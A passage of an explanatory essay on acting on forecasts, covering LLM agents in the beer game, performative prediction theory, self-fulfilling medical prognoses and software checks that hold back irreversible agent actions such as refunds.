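AI agents can do very well in the beer game when there is no storm. In their May 2026 study, Long and colleagues compared them with teams of students at Georgia Tech. In the best configuration, the agents' costs over 20 weeks averaged 652, 80% below the students' average of 3,207. These agents used a small Qwen model, which the researchers call Qwen-3 4B in the text but Qwen2.5 3B in the results table. They had a spending limit and received up-to-date figures on customer demand, which the students did not.

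The human average is a weak benchmark because a few teams with very high costs dominate it. The eleven teams' costs ranged from 695.5 to 8,784.5, with a median of 1,735. The researchers had excluded a twelfth team, whose costs exceeded 200,000. The agents' costs were 62% below the median but only slightly below the best team's.

The agents were also inconsistent. Long and colleagues ran each model 30 times in a 25-week game with the same demand and prompt:

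| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

With Qwen, the retailer's order in a given week differed little from run to run, but the differences grew towards the factory and as the weeks went on. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". It appeared even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week. A small early difference changes a company's stock and then its next order, which is the order its supplier receives. Drawing 10 or even 100 answers for each order and choosing the most common one did not help. Long and colleagues conclude that the model has no stable ordering policy, so repeated sampling reproduces the same mistakes, such as overreacting to backlogs.

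### Spending limits and further training

Long and colleagues found two remedies that worked. One limited each agent's total spending to twice total customer demand. It cut Qwen's average cost in the 25-week game by 22%, its highest cost by 45%, and the relative spread between runs from 26% to 12%. In the shorter game, budget limits lowered average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick.

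The limit blocks the enormous orders that an agent places after running out of stock, but it doesn't change the agent's reasoning. Setting it also requires a forecast, because a firm does not know total demand in advance. A limit that is too high prevents little, and one that is too low stops the agent from responding to a real rise in demand. Amar's supply chains had a limit of 60 units per order, with average demand of 12, and agents could not spend more cash than they had. The software blocked only 9 of 864 orders, eight of them for lack of cash, yet the variance of the supplier's orders averaged between 13 and 179 times that of customer demand.

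A daily cap of twice average demand would probably have done little to limit over-ordering in the typhoon case. Opus's 46.8 extra units, spread over four companies and five days, come to about 2.3 per company per day. Added to normal orders of about 4, that makes about 6.3, which is still below the cap. The agents ordered a little too much every day, so no single order had to be large. A firm could instead limit the total extra stock ordered in response to a warning, and allow it only at the company behind the port.

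The second remedy was further training. The researchers trained a single Qwen model shared by all four companies. They had it play groups of simulated games with random demand, compared the costs within each group, and adjusted the model to make the cheaper decisions more likely. Its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, its highest from 2,847 to 1,353, and the relative spread from 26% to 13%. Adding the spending limit to the trained model improved the results only slightly further.

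When each company trained its own model on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. This is a serious obstacle because independent firms rarely tell each other their costs, and users can't retrain many of the strongest models this way. The training also covered only variations in demand, and nobody has tested whether it would teach an agent to respond sensibly to a warning about supply.

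### Early alerts about drug shortages

Another simulation suggests that agents' responses to warnings depend heavily on their instructions. In *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), language models played drug manufacturers, a group of hospitals buying from them, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can issue public alerts. The simulation compared a policy of alerting only about confirmed shortages with one that let the FDA agent warn of likely ones. Early warnings raised the hospitals' average stockpiling from 7.7% to 16.9%, but total drug supply hardly changed because the manufacturers were too unsure of future demand to add capacity. The hospitals had less to lose, since storing a spare unit cost much less than the penalty for running out.

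The buyer's prompt told it to stockpile only on credible signals, "such as FDA alerts", so an agent that bought more after an alert was partly following instructions, even though the buying looks like panic. The result is weak evidence that agents overreact to forecasts by nature, and it can't show that the hospitals took the predicted shortage as fact. But it does show that one line in a prompt may turn a tentative warning into a reason to buy.

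Alerts could also shorten simulated shortages. In a separate test on 11 historical shortages, Cui and colleagues used the policy meant for confirmed shortages, with and without announcements. The simulated shortages lasted on average 4.5% longer than the real ones with announcements and 19.1% longer without them. Without announcements, hospitals still stockpiled once deliveries fell short, and manufacturers, with no public signal to rely on, were more reluctant to expand.

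## Forecasts that change what they forecast

The agents' orders could not change the typhoon's path. But a public alert about a drug shortage can affect whether the shortage happens, because hospitals may stockpile in response and cause it, or manufacturers may expand production and prevent it. Anyone who acts on such a forecast has to account for how their actions could change the outcome. The shop manager didn't do this when he or she assumed delivery was almost certain and skipped the call that usually secured it.

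### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an imaginary bank that was flourishing in 1932 until a rumour spread that it was insolvent. Depositors queued to take out their money, the queues alarmed other depositors, and the bank failed. Merton, a sociologist, used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He contrasts this with predicting the return of Halley's comet, which has no effect on the comet's orbit.

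A sound bank can fail in this way. Suppose it owes 100 depositors $1,000 each. It holds $30,000 in cash, and loans that will bring in $80,000 over time but would fetch only $50,000 if sold today. The bank can survive up to 46 withdrawals. If 47 people ask for their money at once, it has to sell so many loans cheaply that the rest can't cover the remaining accounts. If all 100 ask, 80 get their money and 20 get nothing.

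Now suppose a depositor expects either a full run or no run. If there is no run, withdrawing costs her $20 in lost interest. If there is a run, queuing gives her a four-in-five chance of recovering her $1,000, while staying at home gives her nothing. She should queue if she thinks the chance of a run is above about 2.4%. A depositor who is 95% sure there will be no run will therefore queue. Reminding her that the run may never happen wouldn't change her decision, because she is insuring against a loss, like the person who carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30%. A false rumour can therefore destroy a bank even if no depositor mistakes a forecast for a fact. Similarly, resellers who inflate their orders because they expect a shortage can help to create one.

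Merton also mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which most writers now call self-defeating. A navigation app predicts that a side road will be the fastest way home from a concert, and so many drivers take it that it jams. A forecast of a landslide victory may persuade some voters to stay at home, which changes the margin.

Sometimes the forecaster wants the forecast to fail. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) gives the example of American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate in order to help them. If the help works, these pupils graduate and the warnings look wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts hospital forecasts of readmission and death. A high predicted risk that a patient will return after discharge can lead staff to arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient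 at home, whereas a high predicted risk of death can lead them to stop treatment, and the patient dies.

### Retraining on the results

When people react to a forecast, the data it was built on go out of date. The usual response is to retrain, which means refitting the forecast to the newest data. But people will react to the new forecast too, so it isn't obvious that the forecast will ever stop changing.

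Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when it does. They write θ for the settings of a predictive model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results once people act on its predictions. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a piece of data Z. What matters to the forecaster is the performative risk, the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

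PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ appears twice, in the loss and in the data. A forecaster who retrains adjusts θ in the loss but treats the data as fixed. A model is performatively stable if retraining would leave it unchanged, so that it is the best model for the data it produces. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast every summer of how many thousand people a day will visit a local festival. Average attendance turns out to be 10 + aθ, where θ is the published forecast. If people like crowds, a is positive, and if they avoid them, it is negative. Each year the newspaper publishes the previous year's average as its new forecast, which is the best choice under a squared penalty if the forecast has no effect. Starting from a forecast of 0, it publishes:

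| Year | a = 0.5 | a = −0.5 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 47.5 |
| 5 | 18.75 | 6.25 | 81.25 |
| Tends to | 20 | about 6.7 | no limit |

A stable forecast must equal the attendance it produces, so θ = 10 + aθ, which gives θ = 10/(1 − a). Each retraining multiplies the distance from that value by a. When a is 0.5, the distance halves every year. When a is −0.5, it also changes sign, so forecasts alternate between too high and too low. When a is 1.5, the distance grows, and the forecast keeps rising until everyone in town attends.

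Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call the map from models to data ε-sensitive if changing the model's settings by one unit moves the data by at most ε. They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that one would have to shift the probability to turn one distribution into the other. Two more numbers describe the loss. It must curve upwards by at least γ everywhere, and β limits how fast its slope can change as the settings or the data change. Retraining then converges to a single stable model whenever

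ε < γ/β

and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. For the newspaper's squared penalty, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the size of a, so the condition is that a lies between −1 and 1.

If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. In one of their examples, which fits the drivers leaving the concert, no forecast is stable. Suppose drivers avoid a road if the forecast chance of a jam is at least 50%, and otherwise all take it and jam it. If the forecast is retrained each day on what happened the day before, it alternates between 100% and 0% and is wrong every time. The best forecast is exactly 50%. Drivers then avoid the road and it stays clear, so the forecast is still off by 50 percentage points, but its squared error is 0.25 instead of 1.

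### A stable forecast can be a poor one

At the festival, the stable forecast is also the best one, because its only error is the unavoidable day-to-day variation in attendance. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ. Suppose that a coin's chance of heads is 62%, plus a quarter of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. (In the full example, a second type of coin favours tails to the same degree.) With a squared penalty, three forecasts compare as follows:

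| Forecast | Published chance of heads | Real chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 62% | 65% | 0.2284 |
| Stable | 66% | 66% | 0.2244 |
| Best | 74% | 68% | 0.2212 |

The best forecast is off by six percentage points, and anyone who checked it against the results would want to correct it. It scores best because it makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. Exaggerating the festival forecast doesn't improve its score, because that forecast changes the average attendance but not the spread.

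The coin example also shows that "best" here only means having the smallest error. A bank that cared only about the accuracy of its default forecasts could improve it by charging its worst borrowers so much interest that they would almost certainly default. Kim and Perdomo therefore separate forecasting outcomes from steering them. A school that only wants pupils to graduate would use a loss that depends on whether they graduate, regardless of whether the forecast was right.

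The gap between the stable model and the best one can be much larger than it is in the coin example. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove that retraining can converge to the worst model available. Their abstract example can be applied to a bus company with ten buses. Suppose more frequent service attracts more passengers, so that when θ buses run, each takes £60 × θ a day in fares, and running all θ buses costs £50 × θ² a day. With all ten running, the company takes £6,000 a day, spends £5,000 and makes £1,000.

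Its planner sees that each bus takes £600 and assumes this will hold however many buses run. Six buses then seem best, with an expected profit of £1,800. But with only six buses, passengers drift away and each bus takes £360, so the profit is £360. The planner responds by cutting the service again, to an average of 3.6 buses, and the profit falls to about £130. The cuts continue towards no service, where the forecast that a bus would take almost nothing is accurate. The planner gets no warning from the forecast errors, because they shrink each year. Miller and colleagues show that this can happen when ε lies between half of γ/β and γ/β, a range in which retraining is guaranteed to converge.

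Stability is popular partly because it is easy to verify. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), explains that checking whether a model is stable requires only that model and the data it produced. Showing that a model is optimal requires knowing how people would have reacted to every other model.

### When the world is changing too

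The festival's attendance may also depend on the weather and the line-up. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, extend the theory to data that change partly because of the forecast and partly for outside reasons. At time t, the data come from

(1 − α) D(θ) + α P

where P is an outside distribution that the forecast doesn't affect, α is its share, and both can change over time. The outside share makes retraining more likely to settle, because the condition on ε loosens to γ/((1 − α)β).

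Suppose that a is 1.5, so that the newspaper's forecasts would normally diverge, but that half of the festival's days draw coach parties who never read the newspaper. Those days average 10 thousand visitors. Average attendance over the whole festival, in thousands, is then 10 + 0.75θ, and retraining leads to a stable forecast of 40 thousand. If average attendance on the coach days rises to 12 thousand, the stable forecast rises to 44 thousand, and retraining has to move the forecast there. The extra coach visitors directly add only 1 thousand to average attendance over the festival, but readers' reactions turn this into a rise of 4 thousand in the stable forecast.

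Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from retraining, compared with always using the current stable model, is limited by how far the stable model moves over time. They tested this in a simulation, based on data about 30,000 credit-card customers, in which loan applicants adjusted their finances to improve their scores. Giving the outside part of the data a larger share reduced the extra loss when that part stayed fixed, but increased it when that part changed at random. Frequent retraining therefore works well against slow outside change but poorly against unpredictable change. Because a formula determined the applicants' reactions, the experiment illustrates the theory but doesn't show how strongly real borrowers react.

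To find the best forecast instead of a stable one, the forecaster has to learn how people respond. Lee and Zrnic analyse a method that splits the population in half and gives each half a slightly different model. A newspaper could try this with two similar festivals. If it published forecasts of 18 and 22 thousand and the average attendances were 19 and 21, it would learn that a is 0.5 and could go straight to a forecast of 20. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the whole response first and then choosing the best model as though the estimate were exact. Control engineers call this certainty equivalence. This approach brings back the risk of acting on a poor estimate as though it were true, but at least the estimate includes the effect of the forecast.

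### When the outcome seems to confirm the forecast

After the bank fails, whoever started the rumour can point to the failure as proof. Merton calls the result a "reign of error". His main example is the exclusion of Black workers from American trade unions, which white members defended by saying that Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and many jobs, thousands of Black workers took work from employers whose staff were on strike, which seemed to confirm the charge. According to Merton, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries whose unions later admitted Black members. This evidence appeared only after those unions changed their policy, so members could not have found it earlier by counting strikebreakers more carefully.

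van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that the same thing can happen with an accurate medical model. In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival for six months from the growth rate of the tumour, and then treats only the patients with the better forecast. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse forecast, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore stops treating exactly the patients whom the treatment helps.

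Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind:

| | Forecast survival | Survival when all receive treatment | Survival when only slow-growing tumours do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model scores better on a standard test of discrimination. This test measures the chance that the model gives a patient who survives a higher survival forecast than one who dies, counting ties as half. That chance rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

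A calibration check would catch the change, since the model forecasts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. But if the hospital responds by retraining the model, the new forecast will be 20%, the hospital will still withhold treatment, and 20% will survive. The model is then stable and perfectly calibrated, but its data no longer include treated patients with fast-growing tumours, whose survival could reveal the hospital's mistake. Similarly, an employer that lays off a team before its software works can no longer compare the software's work with the team's.

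Good calibration both before and after a hospital starts using a model is not reassuring. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, this can happen only if the hospital treats each group of patients as it did before, or has changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference. If a model leads to better care, some of its original forecasts should turn out wrong. Suppose a hospital correctly identifies patients with a 40% risk of readmission and others with a 10% risk, and follow-up care lowers the first group's risk to 10%. Both groups now have the same risk, so the model's forecasts no longer distinguish patients who will be readmitted from those who won't. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might abandon it when it was doing the most good.

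These proofs assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and that doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody. The researchers' simulations suggest that, under these assumptions, the problem can occur without extreme treatment effects. They don't measure how many hospital models cause harm this way.

Comparing patients' outcomes before and after a model's introduction is better than checking its accuracy, but other changes over the same period can distort the comparison. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to some caregivers at random and withholds it from others. The difference in outcomes between the two groups' patients measures the effect of using the forecast. Kim and Perdomo also use randomly assigned decisions, in their case to train a model that predicts the outcome of each possible decision. A school or hospital can then choose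 its aim after the model has been trained.

### Predicting recovery after cardiac arrest

Doctors can't easily run such a trial when the decision is whether to keep a patient alive. Many people whose hearts have been restarted remain in a coma, and doctors must judge whether they are likely to recover. If the outlook seems hopeless, doctors and relatives may decide to withdraw life support. The patient then almost always dies, and the record shows a poor outcome, as predicted.

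Suppose that doctors predict a poor outcome for 100 patients, 10 of whom would recover if treatment continued. If the doctors withdraw treatment from all 100, the predictions look perfect. If they withdraw it from 80, with no further sign of who might recover, two of the remaining 20 should recover, and the record will show two mistakes in 100 predictions instead of ten. The true error rate of one in ten appears only among the 20 patients whose treatment continued, and in practice even their results may be misleading, because doctors and families don't choose them at random.

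*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* tried to estimate how many patients this affects. Of 2,391 comatose survivors of cardiac arrest, 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. When 38 experts reviewed those cases, they judged that 913 of the patients, or 64%, had had some chance of recovery. How many would have recovered is unknown, because some of those chances may have been small and the experts' judgements are themselves forecasts that nobody can now check. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of research on severe brain injuries, offers a little direct evidence that mistakes happen, though not of how often. It mentions patients who recovered well after doctors had delayed withdrawal only to allow for organ donation.

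Current guidelines try to prevent early and poorly supported predictions. Resuscitation Council UK (2025), following the European guidelines, advises doctors to wait until at least 72 hours after the heart restarts before reaching a conclusion. They must first rule out sedatives and other drugs that could make a patient seem less responsive. A poor outcome is likely only if at least two of these signs are present:

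- no pupil or corneal reflexes at 72 hours or later
- no response in the brain's cortex to electrical stimulation of a nerve, on both sides
- a severely abnormal recording of brain waves after the first 24 hours
- a high blood level of neuron-specific enolase, a marker of brain injury, at 48 or 72 hours
- continuous muscle jerks within the first 72 hours
- widespread damage on a brain scan

Under the guidance, doctors should also discuss withdrawal separately from the prognosis, and consider the patient's age, other illnesses and wishes. This separation helps distinguish a sound decision from a mistaken one. A family that stops treatment because the patient would not have wanted to live with severe disability may have properly weighed the small chance of a good recovery. A doctor who recommends withdrawal on the first day because the patient "won't wake up" has mistaken a forecast for a fact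 if a reminder of the uncertainty would have led the doctor to wait. All three premises for waiting hold here: withdrawal is irreversible, better information will arrive within days, and the decision can usually wait for it.

The evidence for the rule itself is fairly strong. *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025* (Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of the previous version, covering 1,791 patients. None found a patient who recovered after the rule had predicted a poor outcome, although the margins of error allow for the rule making this mistake in up to 3.7% of patients who recover. One of the studies used a Korean registry in which doctors withdrew life support from only 12 patients, or 0.9%, so few of the predictions could have been self-fulfilling. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without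 withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) also covers patients whose treatment had continued, at several German hospitals.

Because the rule is so cautious, it often gives no answer. The earlier version left almost half of the patients in those studies without a clear prognosis, and 21% of these recovered. Doctors who took an unclear prognosis to mean no recovery would have ended treatment for many of them. The 2025 version adds signs of a good outcome, partly to reduce the number of unclear cases. *The neurological phoenix* notes that the new version formally recognises such cases and calls for longer observation.

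Researchers can also separate the person who predicts from the people who decide. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* describes the protocol for a trial of treatments after cardiac arrest, in which an outside physician who doesn't know which treatment a patient received makes the prognosis and gives no advice about withdrawing life support. This keeps the physician's hopes for a treatment from influencing the prognosis, but the prognosis can still influence the outcome because the doctors who decide hear it.

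### Expectations worth acting on

People are often right to act on an expectation that comes true only if they act on it. The United States has insured bank deposits since 1934, and the insurance works largely because depositors trust it. Suppose the government guarantees every account in the bank with 100 depositors. Queuing still costs $20 in lost interest if there is no run, but staying at home no longer risks the $1,000. Nobody has a reason to queue, so the bank survives and the government pays nothing.

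The guarantee changes what each depositor stands to lose, so she doesn't need to know what the others believe. If the bank's president had only announced a more cheerful forecast, a depositor who doubted that the others believed him would still have queued. But a guarantee can't make bad loans good. If the bank is insolvent, it will still fail and the government will have to pay. Depositors who no longer worry about their money also have less reason to notice when a bank takes foolish risks.

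Forecasts can also be used to steer outcomes, but only within limits. If the festival's organisers want a larger crowd and a is 0.5, they could announce 30 thousand visitors a day. Only 25 thousand would come, and readers would probably trust the next announcement less. Twenty thousand is the only figure people can keep believing year after year. Fybish and Susnjak describe a disagreement about how far forecasters should go. Some welcome the influence of forecasts as a way to get better outcomes, while others try to model people's reactions and correct for them. The philosopher Khosrowi, whom they cite, rejects both approaches, because the first can undermine a forecast's credibility and the second can sacrifice real benefits.

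Shared plans avoid much of this difficulty because the people who make the forecast also fulfil it. Suppose a roofer books a crane for Friday because the bricklayer has promised that the walls will be ready, and the bricklayer works late on Thursday because the crane is coming. Judging only by past jobs, each might have put the chance of finishing on time at 60% and refused to commit. Once both have committed, the chance may be more like 95%. The roofer is right to use the higher figure when deciding whether to book if his booking really affects how late the bricklayer works. If the bricklayer is ill and nobody has told the roofer, the booking won't get the walls finished, and the roofer needs to check them before the crane lifts anything.

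## Requiring a check before a step that cannot be undone

A roofer who is running late may skip checking the walls and rely on the bricklayer's promise. Software can enforce the check, because the programs that carry out an agent's actions can hold back an irreversible one until the required observation has come in.

Suppose an agent handles customer service for an online shop, and a customer wants a £60 refund for some headphones. The shop pays refunds only after the goods are back. The courier expected to deliver them to the warehouse by ten o'clock, and it is now eleven.

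### One refund from start to finish

The agent first marks each of its beliefs as predicted or observed:

| Belief | Source | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The headphones cost £60 | Order record, read at 11:00 | Observed |
| Nobody has refunded them yet | Payment record, read at 11:00 | Observed |
| They are back in the warehouse | Courier's estimate | Predicted |

Next, the agent classifies the action by whether it can be undone. Looking up an order changes nothing, so it needs no precaution. Paying £60 to a card is hard to reverse, so the agent treats it as irreversible.

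The agent then states the preconditions for the payment. The warehouse must have scanned the headphones in, the shop must not have refunded them already, and the customer must have paid at least £60. At the moment of payment, the software reads all three from the shop's records again. If there is no scan, the software holds the payment, even if the courier usually delivers on time.

After the payment goes out, the software confirms the postcondition, which is that the payment record shows exactly one £60 refund for these headphones. A check for at least one refund would miss a double payment. The agent waits for this confirmation before telling the customer that the money is on its way.

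An early form of this procedure ran on Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms at the Stanford Research Institute. Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson described its execution monitor in 1972. For each step of a plan, the monitor stored the conditions needed for the rest of the plan to work. Before acting, it searched for the latest step whose conditions held, so Shakey could repeat a step that had failed or skip one that had become unnecessary by chance. The monitor checked the conditions against Shakey's stored model of the rooms, so an error in the model could still make the check wrong.

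### Keeping guesses out of shared records

Labeling a belief as a prediction does little good if the agent drops the label when it saves the belief. The label had already been lost when the shop assistant read "50 in stock", and when anyone trusted the calendar entry for the flight nobody had paid for.

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared memory for agents that marks each record as tentative or committed. New records start as tentative, and other agents normally can't see them. The software commits a record only after checking that it has enough evidence, is in date, doesn't conflict with a newer or more authoritative record, and doesn't depend on a record that is being withdrawn. While a record is tentative, the software blocks irreversible actions such as refunds. If a committed record later turns out to be wrong, the software traces everything derived from it, withdraws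 the beliefs, sets the summaries aside for rebuilding, and flags any refund already paid as irreversible.

The researchers compared MemTX with eight other methods on 90 scripted cases. Sixty contained a trap, such as a faulty tool result or a late update, and thirty were ordinary jobs, so a method that blocked everything would score badly. MemTX succeeded in 76–96% of cases, depending on the language model, and had the highest success rate with four of the five models. With the strongest model, GPT-5.5, another method scored 78% and MemTX 76%, a statistical tie. In a separate test of 24 refund episodes, MemTX was the only method that never led to a wrong irreversible action with any model. The method that had tied with it on GPT-5.5 had a harm rate of 25%.

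Li and colleagues wrote these cases around the failures that MemTX addresses, so the scores don't show how often it would help in a real shop. MemTX also failed six of 56 harder cases in a scripted run without a language model. In four of the six, a faulty tool result led straight to an irreversible action before there was any commit for MemTX to inspect.

MemTX can commit a record of something nobody has observed. A record passes the evidence check if its writer's stated confidence is at least 0.6 or if the source is highly trusted. An agent that was 70% confident that the headphones had arrived could therefore commit that belief without anyone having looked. A stricter version of the block also requires at least one record that has passed every check, but that record can be unrelated to the refund. The shop would need its own rule that only a warehouse scan counts as evidence of arrival.

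### Checking an action before it runs

Some mistakes can be detected from the action alone. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that inspects computer commands before they run. It checks that the command is well formed, that the named tool is installed, and that the tool's help text lists the options used. On 9,930 commands, four-fifths of them with a deliberate mistake, the program caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. When it was changed to accept one ambiguous kind of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% and it missed no additional mistakes. A typical check took 2.55 milliseconds.

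Many of these invalid commands would have done no harm, because the computer would have returned an error message. Edits to files are more dangerous. Suppose an agent reads a program and decides to replace lines 40 to 52. It relies on a forecast that nobody will add or remove a line above them before the edit. When Althoubi shifted the text by a single line, edits addressed by line number damaged 99.1% of files without an error message. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced never did this, because they failed if there was no unique match. The quotation acts as a precondition that the computer checks as it makes the edit.

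A refund also has to follow the shop's rules and the customer's wishes. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system that checks both before an agent changes a record. Ordinary code checks facts in the tool results, such as dates and amounts, while a separate model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for a cancellation. If a check fails, the agent gets an explanation and a chance to revise. In the paper's tests of six agents handling airline customers, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose with the checks for four agents and fell for two.

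The same study also tested sending back every proposed change once without checking anything. GPT-4.1's rate of success in all three attempts rose only from 26% to 28%, compared with 40% under the real checks. The rate for gpt-oss-120b rose from 32% to 42%, as much as it did with the real checks. For some agents, then, most of the benefit may come from being prompted to look again, much as a reminder is enough for an agent that has mistaken a forecast for a fact.

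Checks of this kind catch only the errors that someone thought to ask about. Of 101 wrong changes in the development data, 42 passed every question, because the questions covered the company's policy and these agents had misread the customer's request. The system also lets a proposal through unchecked once the agent has used its two revisions. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but for an irreversible payment it would be safer to stop and bring in a person.

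### When the world changes after the check

Suppose the agent sees at 11:00 that nobody has refunded the headphones and pays at 11:01, but a human colleague pays the same refund in between. The agent's observation was correct at 11:00, but paying at 11:01 relied on a forecast that nothing had changed since. The same thing can happen when the agent reads an out-of-date copy of a database, or when one of its own earlier requests takes effect late. Programmers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race.

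Checking again just before paying shortens the gap between the check and the payment but doesn't close it. A database can close it by checking and writing in a single operation, which marks the headphones as refunded only if they haven't been refunded already. If an outside company makes the payment, the shop can first use this kind of operation to claim the refund in its own database, then request the payment only if the claim succeeds.

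In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared several such checks on a real database. They used sixteen kinds of operation, such as deleting a file or granting someone access, and changed the data at the worst possible moment. Only some of these changes made the operation unsafe. Each record had a version number that increased with every change.

| Check | Attempts with an unsafe result | Blocked despite a harmless change |
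|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% |
| Write only if the version number is the same | 0% | 80% |
| Write only if the safety conditions still hold | 0% | 0% |

Checking first looks useless here only because the experimenters made every change happen between the check and the write. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts that checked first had an unsafe result, while the rate for writing without a check reached 66% in one setting. A separate check is much better than none as long as the write follows immediately.

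The last two rows show why out-of-date information is sometimes safe to act on. If a colleague adds a note to the customer's order, the order's version number goes up, and a version check blocks the refund. A check on the conditions covers only the scan, the earlier payments and the amount, so the refund goes ahead. Shakey's monitor similarly ignored any change that the rest of the plan didn't depend on.

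The condition check depends on someone listing the right conditions. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their lists left out, such as an expired approval, and the condition check missed all five. The version check stopped the three that changed the record itself but missed the other two, including a file that another job had just started to use, because that information was in a different table. A shop that doubts its list could use both checks for large refunds and accept some needless blocks.

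The version number also has to come from the software that read the record. When the researchers let the agents supply it, 43.7% of the proposals from one small model, Phi-4-mini, contained a different number from the one it had seen. Sometimes that number happened to match the record's new version, so the check passed when it should have failed. This led to unsafe changes in 14.7% of the model's decisions, compared with none when the software used the number it had saved.

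Blocking an unsafe action doesn't stop the agent from trying it again. When Zheng and colleagues told four small models only that the version had changed, and showed them a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models retried 48.2% of the time. The retry rate fell to 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and its current value.

### When no answer comes back

Suppose the agent sends the payment and the connection times out. The payment may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the reply was lost. An agent that treats the missing reply as proof of failure will send the payment again, and will pay twice if the first one went through. This error is the opposite of false success, because the agent believes a finished job is unfinished.

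*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a small program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks the result of a request before repeating it. After an unclear reply, the program checks whether the request had its intended effect. If it did, the program stops. If it didn't, the program sends the request again. If the program can't tell, it waits and checks once more. Every request also carries an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat and ignore it.

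The program was tested in a simulated office, with 25 runs of each task at each level of faults. In one task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message. When faults were frequent, the agent duplicated an action in 72% of runs without the program and 20% with it. For the task of recording an invoice, the figures were 76% and 20%. The comparison overstates the program's benefit, because the agent without it was instructed to retry without checking.

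A separate test suggests that the gain came from checking, not from retrying more carefully. An agent that checked but never retried succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for one that checked and then retried if necessary, and 58% for one that retried without checking. The gap between the first two is small enough that it could be due to chance. An agent that never retries also leaves someone else to follow up on the payments that actually failed.

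Some duplicates remained in the main test even with the program, and delayed updates are a likely cause. If a database takes a few seconds to show a new refund, an agent that checks too soon will see none and pay again. The idempotency key should catch this if the payment service supports such keys. But in this design the key depends partly on which agent sent the request, so it would not catch a refund that another agent had already paid. A key built from the order number and the returned item would catch both kinds of duplicate.

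### Starting early and discarding the work

An agent can keep working while it waits for an observation. Computer processors have done this for decades, using a technique called speculative execution. When a program reaches a branch and the result that decides the direction isn't ready, the processor predicts the direction and continues, keeping the results separate. If the prediction proves right, it makes them final. Otherwise, it discards them and goes back to the branch. The processor can act on a forecast without treating it as fact because nothing becomes final until the real result arrives. Even so, discarded work can leave faint traces inside the processor, which attackers have learned to read.

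Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, adapted the idea to language-model agents. While a slow model, tool or person works out an answer, a fast model guesses it, and the system starts on the step that would come next. In the shop, it could look up whether the headphones qualify for a return while the customer is still typing. The guesses were right up to 55% of the time and cut the total time by up to 20%. If a guess takes no time and is right with probability p, the saving on a long task is

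p ÷ (1 + p)

The saving is about 35% when p is 0.55. Even perfect guesses would save only half, because this version predicts one step ahead and can overlap only two steps at a time.

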